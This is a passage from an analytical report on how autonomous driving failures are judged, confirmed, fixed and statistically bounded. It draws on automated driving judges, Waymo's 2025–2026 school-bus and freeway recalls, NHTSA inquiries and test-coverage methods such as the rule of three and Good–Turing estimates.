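People can't rate every path that every version of a driving model proposes, so *WOD-E2E* has raters score a few paths and uses software to apply their scores to new ones. For each scene, the raters choose three possible five-second paths, at least one of them good, and score each out of 10. They take off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. They can take off more when a path has several faults.

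A model's path gets a rated path's score if it stays close enough to that path. At 11 m/s or more, it must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Beyond those limits the score drops quickly, so a path 1.5 metres to the side of one rated 10 would score 3.2 at the three-second check. The software uses the best match among the three rated paths, averages the two checks and raises any result below 4 to 4.

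This is a reasonable way to compare models, because it accepts more than one good way to drive, but it is less useful for rating severity. Under the standard deductions, a path with a single safety fault scores 8, above the 6 that counts as safe and feasible. Scores also cannot fall below 4, so a path that runs harmlessly between two rated paths can score the same as one that hits a pedestrian.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to decide which rules apply in a scene. Fixed formulas then score the driving on rules such as keeping to the lane, avoiding collisions and making progress. A car that crosses the centre line to pass a stopped truck breaks the lane rule, but the model can switch that rule off.

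Annotators judged whether the driving was reasonable in recordings of human drivers that had scored badly on the rules. On 1,083 test clips, DriveJudge had an AUC of 78.9, compared with 57.7 for a score that always applies every rule. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a reasonable clip scores higher than an unreasonable one, so guessing gives 50. The gain is large, but DriveJudge would still rank about one such pair in five in the wrong order.

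Li, Gao and colleagues checked an automated judge more directly in *PlanContext* (2026), which tests whether driving models respond sensibly when their navigation instruction changes. Software marks each response as right or wrong. Three reviewers who didn't know the software's marks inspected 11,500 responses, from 23 models in 500 cases. After discussion, they disagreed with about 0.7% of the marks, or roughly 80.

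That is a good result, but chance could account for much of the agreement. The model had to change lanes in 2,716 of the benchmark's 9,561 cases, and several models succeeded in less than 1% of those. A reviewer who marked all of those models' lane changes as failures without looking would agree with the software almost every time. Kappa would correct for this. The reviewers also reached the 0.7% figure after discussion, so it doesn't show how often they disagreed at first.

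Aburaddaha and Rawashdeh (2026), in *From Cloud to Edge*, give a small example of how much lower agreement can be after correcting for chance. They compared software that grades potholes as low, medium or high severity with the consensus of human graders:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Small local models and human consensus | 0.268 |
| Large cloud model and human consensus | 0.321 |
| Pairs of human graders, on average | 0.453 |

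The cloud model matched the human consensus on 55% of potholes, but chance alone would give about 34%. The consensus covers only 38 potholes, so these figures are rough. In a separate run, the model gave different grades to 8 of the 38, and its kappa was 0.479.

The researchers also compared written warnings from the two systems. Three people who didn't know which system had written each warning rated the local system's as safer, by 4.18 to 3.65 out of 5, but an automated judge ranked the systems the other way round.

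### How human blind spots pass into a judge

An automated judge trained on human ratings can avoid some of the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers miss 15% of red-light failures at random, the other 85% are still labeled correctly, and the judge may learn to flag nearly all of them. But if reviewers always miss failures involving cyclists hidden behind parked vans, they label every such clip "no failure", and the judge learns to pass them. Testing the judge against labels from the same reviewers won't reveal the problem, because the test will count any of these failures the judge does flag as a false alarm.

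DriveJudge's training method makes this more likely. When annotators call a clip reasonable but a rule gives it a low score, the training data mark that rule as irrelevant. This is right when a car passes a stopped truck. But if the car passed too close to a pedestrian and the annotator didn't notice, the rule was correct, and the model learns to ignore it in similar scenes. The training data can mark even the collision rules as irrelevant, although the model's instructions describe them as always critical.

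DriveJudge's seven rules also have gaps. None covers traffic lights, although the researchers give driving straight through a red light as an example of unreasonable driving. A car that ran a red light smoothly at an empty junction could get a high score whichever rules the model chose. The formulas also use recorded object positions, so an unlabelled motorcycle can't lower the score.

Training on better labels should help. In Kang and colleagues' tests, 76% of their tool's top suggestions were correct on their own company's data, compared with 69% on Lyft's. They attribute the difference mainly to a detector trained on labels that experts had already audited. A company should also test its judge on failures that its reviewers missed and someone else reported, because a judge that copies the reviewers will get these cases wrong.

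### What dropping ambiguous cases hides

Several of these projects remove cases that people found hard to decide. *nuReasoning* removes cases that are still ambiguous after expert review. Nguyen and colleagues do the same, and *PlanContext* keeps only cases with clear enough evidence. Removing these cases makes sense when the question has no right answer, and it avoids training a model on arbitrary labels. But the published accuracy then applies only to the clearer cases.

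In Sun and colleagues' second test, DriveJudge had to pick which of two possible paths people preferred, using pairs from *DriveCritic* (2025). The researchers first removed pairs without a clear preference, which reduced the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862. DriveJudge matched the human choice on 82.8% of the remaining pairs. If it did no better than chance on the 304 removed pairs, it would match about 74% of the full set.

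In many of the removed pairs, both paths were safe and differed only slightly, for example in whether the car crept forward or waited. Leaving those out is reasonable. In fleet review, however, a clip may be ambiguous because rain blurs the camera or a truck hides the crossing, and a driving model is also more likely to fail in those conditions. Dropping such clips could remove examples of the blind spots the company is looking for.

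Penquitt and colleagues kept many doubtful objects by recording how annotators' answers were split, and collected 11 more answers for ambiguous ones. That would cost too much for every clip, but a company could do it for the few that its adjudicator can't settle. The company can also report a range for the failure rate. In the earlier example, reviewers confirmed 5 failures, and each added 3.125 failures per million miles to the estimate. If they had also set aside 3 clips as ambiguous, the estimate would be 15.6 failures per million miles if none of the 3 were real failures and 25.0 if all of them were.

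## Fixing a confirmed failure and checking the fix

Once reviewers have confirmed a failure, the company has to stop it from happening again. The work from confirmed failure to closed case has six steps:

1. Find the cause by replaying the recording and tracing which part of the software made the wrong decision.
2. Search the logs for similar events. The search should go by what the car did, because one kind of mistake can have several causes.
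3. Rate the risk of the whole group of events, including how often they happen.
4. Keep the cars out of the situation, update the software, or do both.
5. Validate the update on the original recordings, on altered versions of them and on tests that the earlier software passed.
6. Watch the updated cars, and decide beforehand what result would reopen the case.

In two recent cases, involving school buses and closed freeway lanes, Waymo's robotaxis repeated a failure after the company had finished updating their software.

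### Robotaxis that stopped for school buses and then drove on

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and stay stopped while its red lights flash and its stop arm (a folding sign on the driver's side) is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus but then passed it too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to a conflict between an existing feature and a software release dated August 20, 2025. The feature kept the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

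Every label the car gave the bus could have been correct, because the error was in the forecast and in how the car acted on it. Neither change looks dangerous by itself, so engineers who tested only the new predictions could easily have missed the problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release across much of the fleet |
| September 22 | A robotaxi slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm is back in |
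| September 25 | Date of the earliest of 12 related citations |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause and write a fix |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out the fix without waiting for the next regular release |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates all the affected vehicles in stages |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

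Waymo's own field monitoring found the September 22 event, which did not lead to a citation. This is a good result for the company's review, since the car hit nothing and a filter for crashes would have missed it. But Waymo only later recognised the event as the first known case of the behaviour. An October analysis of a rise in the rate of such events led the engineers to the cause. A rising rate soon after a new release suggests that the release is responsible, whereas a single clip of a car creeping past a bus could look like a one-off error.

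Outsiders had noticed the problem by then. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta, also on September 22, that the agency learned about from the media. A robotaxi came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and down its other side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

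At that mileage, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the update. The committee's decision came 38 days into that period. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses in the meantime, and the Austin school district asked it to stop driving while children were getting on and off. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would do so, had a software fix or planned a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo agreed to the recall but said its recent fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service.

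### Comparing the risk with human drivers

On October 30 the Field Safety Committee also ordered an analysis of the "comparative safety risk" of the behaviour. When the Safety Board decided on the recall, it had information on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

That comparison matters because a more dangerous human driver may replace a robotaxi that stays off the road. The Robot Report quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. But the district asked Waymo to stop only at certain hours, so a pause would have lost only a small part of that benefit. An average over all driving also doesn't show that the cars were safer than human drivers around school buses.

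In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a researcher on automated vehicle safety, estimates that Waymo's record with school buses was much worse than human drivers', perhaps by a factor of ten. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and notes that Waymo says its cars were better than people to begin with. Checking either claim requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. Suppose the fleet passed 20 buses illegally in 16 million miles, and human drivers illegally pass 0.5% of the stopped buses they meet. The fleet's rate would be 2%, four times the human rate, if it met 1,000 stopped buses, but 0.1%, a fifth of the human rate, if it met 20,000.

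The number of illegal passes is uncertain too. Koopman explains that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing the car. The cameras also seem to change how people drive, since only about 2% of the human drivers they catch offend again. A ticket to one robotaxi doesn't change how the others drive until engineers change the software they share.

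Even a favourable comparison with human drivers would show only how often the cars broke the law, not how severe the violations were. The recall report states that no collisions occurred and that the car's sensors could still detect people while it drove past a bus. This is a fair point about likely harm, but a sensor can't see a child who is hidden behind the bus. In a separate case in January 2026, a robotaxi in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. According to NHTSA, Waymo reported minor injuries. A rating of possible harm would therefore put an illegal pass near the top of the scale, however often human drivers do the same.

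### What a test of the fix has to cover

The update made the car prioritize staying stopped for a bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo released it "following successful validation", but the recall report doesn't describe the tests.

Engineers can test the fix by replaying the recorded events with the new software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. A replay shows whether the car would now wait, but only in scenes someone has already found and with the cause the engineers already know. They should also change the scene, for example by adding a city bus behind the robotaxi or having it approach from a side street. The altered scenes should stay in the set of tests that every later release has to pass, because a change made for other reasons can spoil behaviour that was acceptable before, as happened in the August release.

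A staged update also allows a comparison on the road. Suppose that for some days, updated cars do half the driving near school buses, and reviewers find 11 illegal passes, only one of them by an updated car. If the update made no difference, each pass would be equally likely to be by an updated car or an old one, and the chance of finding one or none by updated cars would be 12 in 2,048, or 0.6%. That would be strong evidence that the fix helps. But Waymo's fleet received 12 citations in about seven weeks, and at that rate it would have received only about three during the 12-day update. Waymo would have needed to also count passes that weren't cited, or to leave the old software on the road for longer, which is hard to justify near children.

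According to The Robot Report, the Austin district wrote that five of its incidents came after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem. The date of an incident doesn't show whether the update failed, because the car might still have been running the old software. Each incident record therefore has to include the car's software version.

### A remote assistant answers "No"

On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, another robotaxi passed a school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The bus had stopped on a four-lane street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty robotaxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

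Three cars then passed the bus. The robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

In this case the software at first responded correctly. It stopped, detected its own uncertainty and requested help, so the failure wasn't a blind spot in the model. The November update probably couldn't have prevented it, because a rule about waiting for active signals doesn't help once the car is treating the signals as inactive. Engineers who searched only for cars that moved off to unblock a bus would have missed this event, although the danger to the children was the same.

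The wording of the question may have contributed, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The four cars that had already gone past may also have made the signals look inactive. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause, and its account doesn't cover what the assistant could see.

A wrong "no" sent an empty car past children boarding a bus, which is much more serious than the slightly longer wait a wrong "yes" would have caused. A company could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a bus. If each assistant wrongly answered "no" once in 200 cases, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 40,000. Errors caused by a blurred picture or an ambiguous question wouldn't be independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Questions about school buses are probably rare enough for reviewers to check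 every answer against the video afterwards, which would at least show how often the assistants are wrong.

### Most of the counted incidents came after the fix

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether Waymo's recall remedy was adequate and what caused the school bus incidents that followed it. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished the update in November 2025. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. In one Austin case, a robotaxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

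Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post on the filing. Waymo's reply and NHTSA's finding can both be true if most of the incidents after the fix happened between November and March.

NHTSA's finding shows that the update did not end the illegal passes, but it doesn't show that the update was useless, because the period after it was much longer. Before the update, from mid-September to November 17, 2025, the fleet drove about 18 million miles. The following year had perhaps 36 school weeks, which comes to 144 million miles at the four million miles a week Waymo gave for February 2026. If NHTSA had counted 12 incidents before the update and 18 after it (invented numbers), most would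 have come after the fix, but the rate per mile would have dropped by 81%. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA's filing marks the real total as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change.

Waymo's reply is also hard to assess. Schools close for the summer, so the months since March include many weeks with few school buses on the road. A citation requires a camera or a witness, and the first known event, in September 2025, led to no citation. We would have much better evidence if we knew how many stopped school buses the cars had met since March and how many they had passed illegally, according to reviewers.

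### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo acted faster when its cars drove into roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended in July, describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, one robotaxi on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. The Field Safety Committee met on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars learn about closures and respond to them.

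On May 18, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. This time the report gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles.

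In the version of the report that NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo promised better performance around construction zones without explaining how. According to the July version, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote assistants do more for a car that enters a construction zone.

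Slowing down is a useful addition because it reduces the harm even when recognition fails. But the car slows only if it detects that it may be among roadworks. A car that classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence would keep its speed.

Waymo began installing the update on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless vehicle by June 29. The report doesn't say whether all the cars that drove on freeways between June 25 and June 29 had the update.

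The failures recurred in the autumn. According to Rivers, the November recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three robotaxis entered an active closure on Route 101 on November 5. California's freeway ban took effect on November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) adds that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles acted because the incursions continued despite Waymo's corrective actions and restrictions. The department also cited a robotaxi that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

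The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company's cars had been using freeways, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. For now, the remedy in the November recall is to keep the cars off freeways, which is certain to work while it lasts but does not repair the software.

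The first events in the November recall came about 14 weeks after the cars returned to freeways, so a company that stopped watching after three months would have stopped too early. Counting lane closures would be a better test than counting weeks. If the old software entered one in every 50 closed lanes it met, the rule of three suggests watching the updated cars get past at least 150 closures without an error. These should be different closures, because seven robotaxis driving between the same cones is closer to one failure than to seven, and the 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days.

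The search for similar events may also have been too narrow. After Phoenix, Waymo worked on closures that it could learn about beforehand, and a month later its cars mishandled cones. If reviewers had searched from the start for every case in which a car came close to a closed lane, even if it turned away late, they might have found the trouble with cones before May 18. If the autumn events had a new cause, the June update may have worked and the search missed something, but if the cause was an old one, the validation was at fault.

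Neither the roadworks events nor the school-bus events injured anyone, yet the committee restricted freeway driving within a day or two and let the cars keep driving around school buses. Speed may explain some of the difference, since a car at freeway speed would probably kill a road worker it hit. Convenience may also explain some of it, since a robotaxi can usually reach its destination without a freeway, but a school bus can appear on almost any street. Koopman suggests less drastic measures for school buses, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid them, and asks whether people outside the company should help decide when its cars stop operating.

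### The regulator's questions as a checklist

NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) a week before Waymo filed the school-bus recall. The letter contains 12 requests that would suit almost any failure of this kind. The table lists them beside what Waymo disclosed in the recall report.

| What NHTSA asked for | What the recall report contains |
|---|---|
| 1. How the car should behave at a stopped bus, and what remote assistants may decide | That it should stay stopped; nothing on assistants |
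| 2. Every vehicle, where it has driven and how many stopped buses it has met | 3,067 vehicles; no count of buses |
| 3. Whether the behaviour varies with place or driving conditions | Nothing |
| 4. Numbers of complaints, field reports, crashes, claims, lawsuits and citations | 12 citations and no collisions |
| 5. The date, place, software version and any request for help in each incident | The date of one event |
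| 6. The causes of each incident, how Waymo learned of it and whether it grounded any cars | One shared cause; field monitoring for one event |
| 7. Copies of the documents on each incident | None |
| 8. Video of each incident, with the car's planned path and its predictions | None |
| 9. Every test and analysis, with the measures used and the findings | "Successful validation" |
| 10. Every relevant change to the system since March 2020 | The August and November releases |
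| 11. Procedures for grounding cars, changing the remote-assistance interface and checking that cars obey bus signals | The names of two committees |
| 12. Waymo's own assessment of the cause and the risk | A short account of each |

A recall report is a short form, so Waymo may have had the information missing from the right-hand column. But an outsider can check little from the report alone.

In the letter, NHTSA defines the behaviour it is investigating as passing a school bus while the bus is preparing to load or unload, is loading or unloading, or is finishing, or at any time while its stop arm is out. The definition doesn't depend on the cause, so it covers both a car that misjudges what a bus is about to do and one that follows a remote assistant's wrong answer. A company could use the same definition to search its own logs.

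For incidents that didn't require a crash report, NHTSA asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it, and video of any remote assistance. It also asked for a view, synchronized with the video, of the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. The video alone would show only that the car stopped and then left, but this view would let a reviewer see whether the car had predicted that the bus would pull away.

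The sixth request covers how Waymo learned of each incident. If most answers were "a citation" or "a news report", the company's filters would be missing failures that other people can see. Koopman similarly asks how other companies would know about such violations before somebody posts a video.

### What a company has to report

Waymo had to answer the letter by January 20, 2026. If a company doesn't answer fully and on time, the government can fine it up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. But a company has to answer only after NHTSA asks, and NHTSA began asking because of a media report.

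Companies must report crashes, however, under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01. Waymo told NHTSA about the January 23, 2026, crash in Santa Monica the same day and filed the required report on January 28. According to the December letter, some illegal passes of school buses are not reportable under the order. A robotaxi that passes a bus without hitting anyone may therefore never appear in the federal crash files, even if it nearly hit a child.

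If a company has no final remedy when it files a recall, it has to describe one later in an amended report, as NHTSA reminded Waymo after a recall over flooded roads. NHTSA also expects eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones, according to its letter acknowledging the June freeway recall. These reports track how many of the recalled products have received the remedy. That count is useful when a garage has to replace a faulty airbag in each car, but it doesn't show whether a software fix works. Waymo had updated every car in the school-bus recall before filing it, so the completion rate was 100% from the start, even though the cars continued to pass school buses.

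## How much of driving human review can cover

Updating every car does nothing about failures that reviewers have never confirmed. A failure can escape review in four ways:

- The situation never occurred in the recorded driving.
- The recordings include it, but no filter or sample selected it.
- A reviewer watched the failure and did not recognise it.
- A new software version created the failure after reviewers had checked the old one.

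Audits of rejected footage can show how much the filters miss, and planted clips can show how much the reviewers miss. But more reviewing can't help when there is no recording, either because the situation hasn't happened yet or the software that will fail hasn't driven yet.

### What 271 million miles can show

One response is to drive enough miles for the driving record to be evidence of safety. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many that would take in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, with miles in place of clips, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a test fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Kalra and Paddock concluded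 that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale.

Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015. At its recent pace, Waymo covers that distance in less than two and a half days. It had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

Passing that mark proves something about the death rate only if no one has died. After one death, the same method requires 435 million miles, and after two it requires 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20%, and about 96 people would die over that distance. At Waymo's mid-2026 pace, driving that far would take 43 years. Waymo counts fatal crashes in a wider category, "serious injury or worse", and doesn't report them separately because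 it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 |

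Three crashes is a small number, but its 95% interval is only 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't explain the gap. Missing police reports might explain a little of it, since Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it has the report.

The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, in five metropolitan areas without much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that the cars are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads. On those streets, Waymo's cars have very probably injured far fewer people than human drivers would have. The record provides little evidence about deaths alone, and even less about roads or weather in which the cars have rarely driven.

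In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Ladkin (2025) quotes Koopman as calling the RAND paper dated and warning of threats to the validity of such calculations. Ladkin adds that two aerospace papers preceded the RAND paper by almost 25 years. One weakness of the formula is that it assumes every mile carries the same mix of risks, so past miles can't be used to establish the safety of a kind of driving they didn't include.

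### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

Reviewers can use their records to estimate roughly how often a failure will be of a kind they haven't seen. Suppose they have sorted 400 confirmed failures into 60 kinds, 30 of which have appeared only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is then about 30/400, or 7.5%.

If each of the 400 failures is treated in turn as the last one found, only the 30 with no match among the others would be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is therefore 30/400, or 7.5%. With 10 kinds that appeared exactly twice, the 95% interval is roughly 4% to 11%.

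The 7.5% is the share of future failures that would be of unseen kinds, not the number of those kinds. A formula ecologists use to estimate unseen species gives a minimum of 30² ÷ (2 × 10), or 45 unseen kinds, but there could be thousands if each is rare enough.

*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking how often surprises occur, a method software engineers have long used to judge whether they have removed enough bugs. If reviewers confirm one failure every 20,000 miles and 7.5% are of a new kind, they find a surprise every 267,000 miles, or about two a day at 557,000 miles a day. The post adds the condition that people must be "really looking", because a team will also stop finding surprises if it no longer searches for them.

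The estimate depends on how finely reviewers divide the failures. If they merged the 60 kinds into 20, of which only four had appeared once, the chance of a new kind would drop to 1% without any change in the driving. Guided searches also tend to make the estimate too low, because they often follow a new failure by looking for more like it, which leaves fewer kinds seen only once. Analysts should therefore use failures from random samples. Even then, the estimate leaves out any kind that the filters or reviewers always miss, and it ignores severity, so a scraped bumper counts as much as a child hit by a car.

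Above all, the next failure has to come from the same mix of driving as the first 400. A new city, season or software release changes the mix. If the first 40 failures in a new city include 10 kinds that appeared nowhere else, the share of new kinds there is 25%, regardless of the older total. A company should keep a separate count for each city, season and release, although each count will be smaller and less certain.

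Fixing known kinds of failure also distorts the percentage. If engineers eliminate kinds that accounted for 200 of the 400 failures, new kinds rise from 7.5% to 15% of failures, even though they appear as often as before. The number of new kinds per million miles is a better guide because fixing old kinds doesn't change it.

### Can a list of scenarios be complete?

Many companies test their software on a list of scenario types, such as a lane change or another car cutting in. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, proposed a way to decide when such a list is long enough. They treated it as the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of football cards a person must buy to get every player:

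1. Count how often each known type occurs in recorded driving.
2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, and choose how common it is, such as 1 in 10,000 scenarios.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the simulations.
5. If the recordings contain more scenarios than that and no new type has turned up, stop collecting.

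For a list of 15 highway types, the number of scenarios needed was about 3,000 when the imaginary type appeared in 1 in 1,000 scenarios, about 30,000 when it appeared in 1 in 10,000, and about 330,000 when it appeared in 1 in 100,000. These numbers are close to those given by the rule of three because the rarest type usually takes longest to appear.

A list that passes is complete only for scenario types at least as common as the imaginary one. Waymo's fleet drives the equivalent of 8.9 million 15-second clips a day. If each clip is one scenario, a type that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios would occur 89 times a day. A list that passes at that level could still lack a rarer type that the fleet encounters dozens of times a day.

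Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four sets of frequencies and assumed that scenarios are independent. They also warn that someone who keeps collecting data in flat country is unlikely to discover what happens in the mountains.

They found that the number of known types made little difference to the result. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, found otherwise with drone recordings of German highways. Their software sorted 9,841 three-second scenes into categories, with the number of categories set beforehand. For an imaginary type of 1 in 1,000, they calculated how many scenes a complete collection would need:

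| Categories | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The same 9,841 scenes would therefore pass with 64 categories and fail with 128. Using more categories creates rarer ones, whose scenes take longer to collect, but using fewer can group dissimilar scenes together. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose the right number. Their figures are approximate because they ran far fewer simulations than the method called for. They also balanced the data to make left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane about equally common, so the frequencies don't match real traffic.

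The data for each scene included only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so the software could not have created a category for standing water or a police officer's hand signals.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) separates the question of whether the list of scenarios describes everything relevant in the driving data from the question of whether the data contain everything relevant in the operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work). Reviewers can make progress on the first question by watching more recordings, but they can't settle the second that way because the evidence they need isn't in the recordings.

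### When most hazards are rare

How much human review can cover depends on how the remaining hazards are distributed. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that there may be so many rare hazards that a company can't reach acceptable safety by test driving and fixing each failure it finds.

Two hypothetical fleets each have 10 failures per million miles. In the first, 100 hazards each cause one failure every 10 million miles. After 271 million miles, reviewers will have had about 27 chances to see each hazard, and engineers could remove nearly all the hazards. In the second, 100,000 hazards each cause one failure every 10 billion miles. The same distance produces about 2,700 failures, nearly all from different hazards, and fixing all of those hazards lowers the failure rate by less than 3%.

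Reviewers can distinguish these fleets by the share of failures that are of a new kind. By the end, that share would be almost zero in the first fleet and about 97% in the second.

Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that real driving is closer to the second case. Some hazards are strange objects, but others are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should go once the person has crossed, but if a construction worker is holding a similar sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that Waymo filed a recall in November 2026 over intersections with manual traffic control. The right action at these intersections also depends on what a person is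 doing, as well as on the signs and signals.

Koopman accepts that a company doesn't have to catch every rare case, only enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable. He thinks reaching that point is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Waymo answers that its fleet has the experience of hundreds of human lifetimes, and that its crash rates wouldn't be so low if it couldn't handle most difficult situations.

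Waymo's injury record is evidence against the most pessimistic version of Koopman's argument, at least on the streets where its cars have driven. But Koopman also expects the cars to meet more rare cases as Waymo expands, and a record from familiar streets can't rule that out. Neither side has published the distribution of hazards that would settle the matter. The two-fleet example also assumes that each repair fixes only one hazard. If teaching a car to stop for one unfamiliar obstruction makes it stop for a thousand others, a long list of rare hazards would take far fewer repairs to cover.

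### A new version makes old evidence less useful

New software can fail in a situation that the old software handled well, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. Replaying old recordings catches some of these failures, but Hauer and colleagues show how a recorded test can lose its value when the software changes. Suppose a car moves into a gap between two others and leaves too little room, and engineers turn the recording into a test. They then make the software more cautious, and in the same test the car stays in its lane. It passes, but because the test no longer includes a lane change, engineers need a different one to find out whether the new version misjudges larger gaps.

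Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that testing a system on recorded drives is generally equivalent to testing it at random, and that each new system needs new test cases. A library of past failures therefore helps reviewers check whether old faults have returned, but does little to reveal faults that a new version introduces.

Mileage has the same problem. Waymo combines the miles of all its releases, which gives the comparison with human drivers more statistical power but can hide a bad release. If Waymo counted only a new release's miles, the whole fleet would have to drive it for 26 days without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers on that measure. Showing the same for deaths would take 16 months without one, and Waymo would probably have replaced the release by then.

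A release could also be much worse than its predecessor and still pass. A release that doubled Waymo's rate of serious crashes would still have only about a tenth of the human rate, and the fleet would have a 73% chance of getting through the 26 days without a serious crash. The school-bus release would have passed too, because the cars that drove past the buses hit nobody.

### The flooded road

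On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo restricted its service the same day, and four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The defect was that on faster roads the cars might slow down for such water but not stop, and could then lose control.

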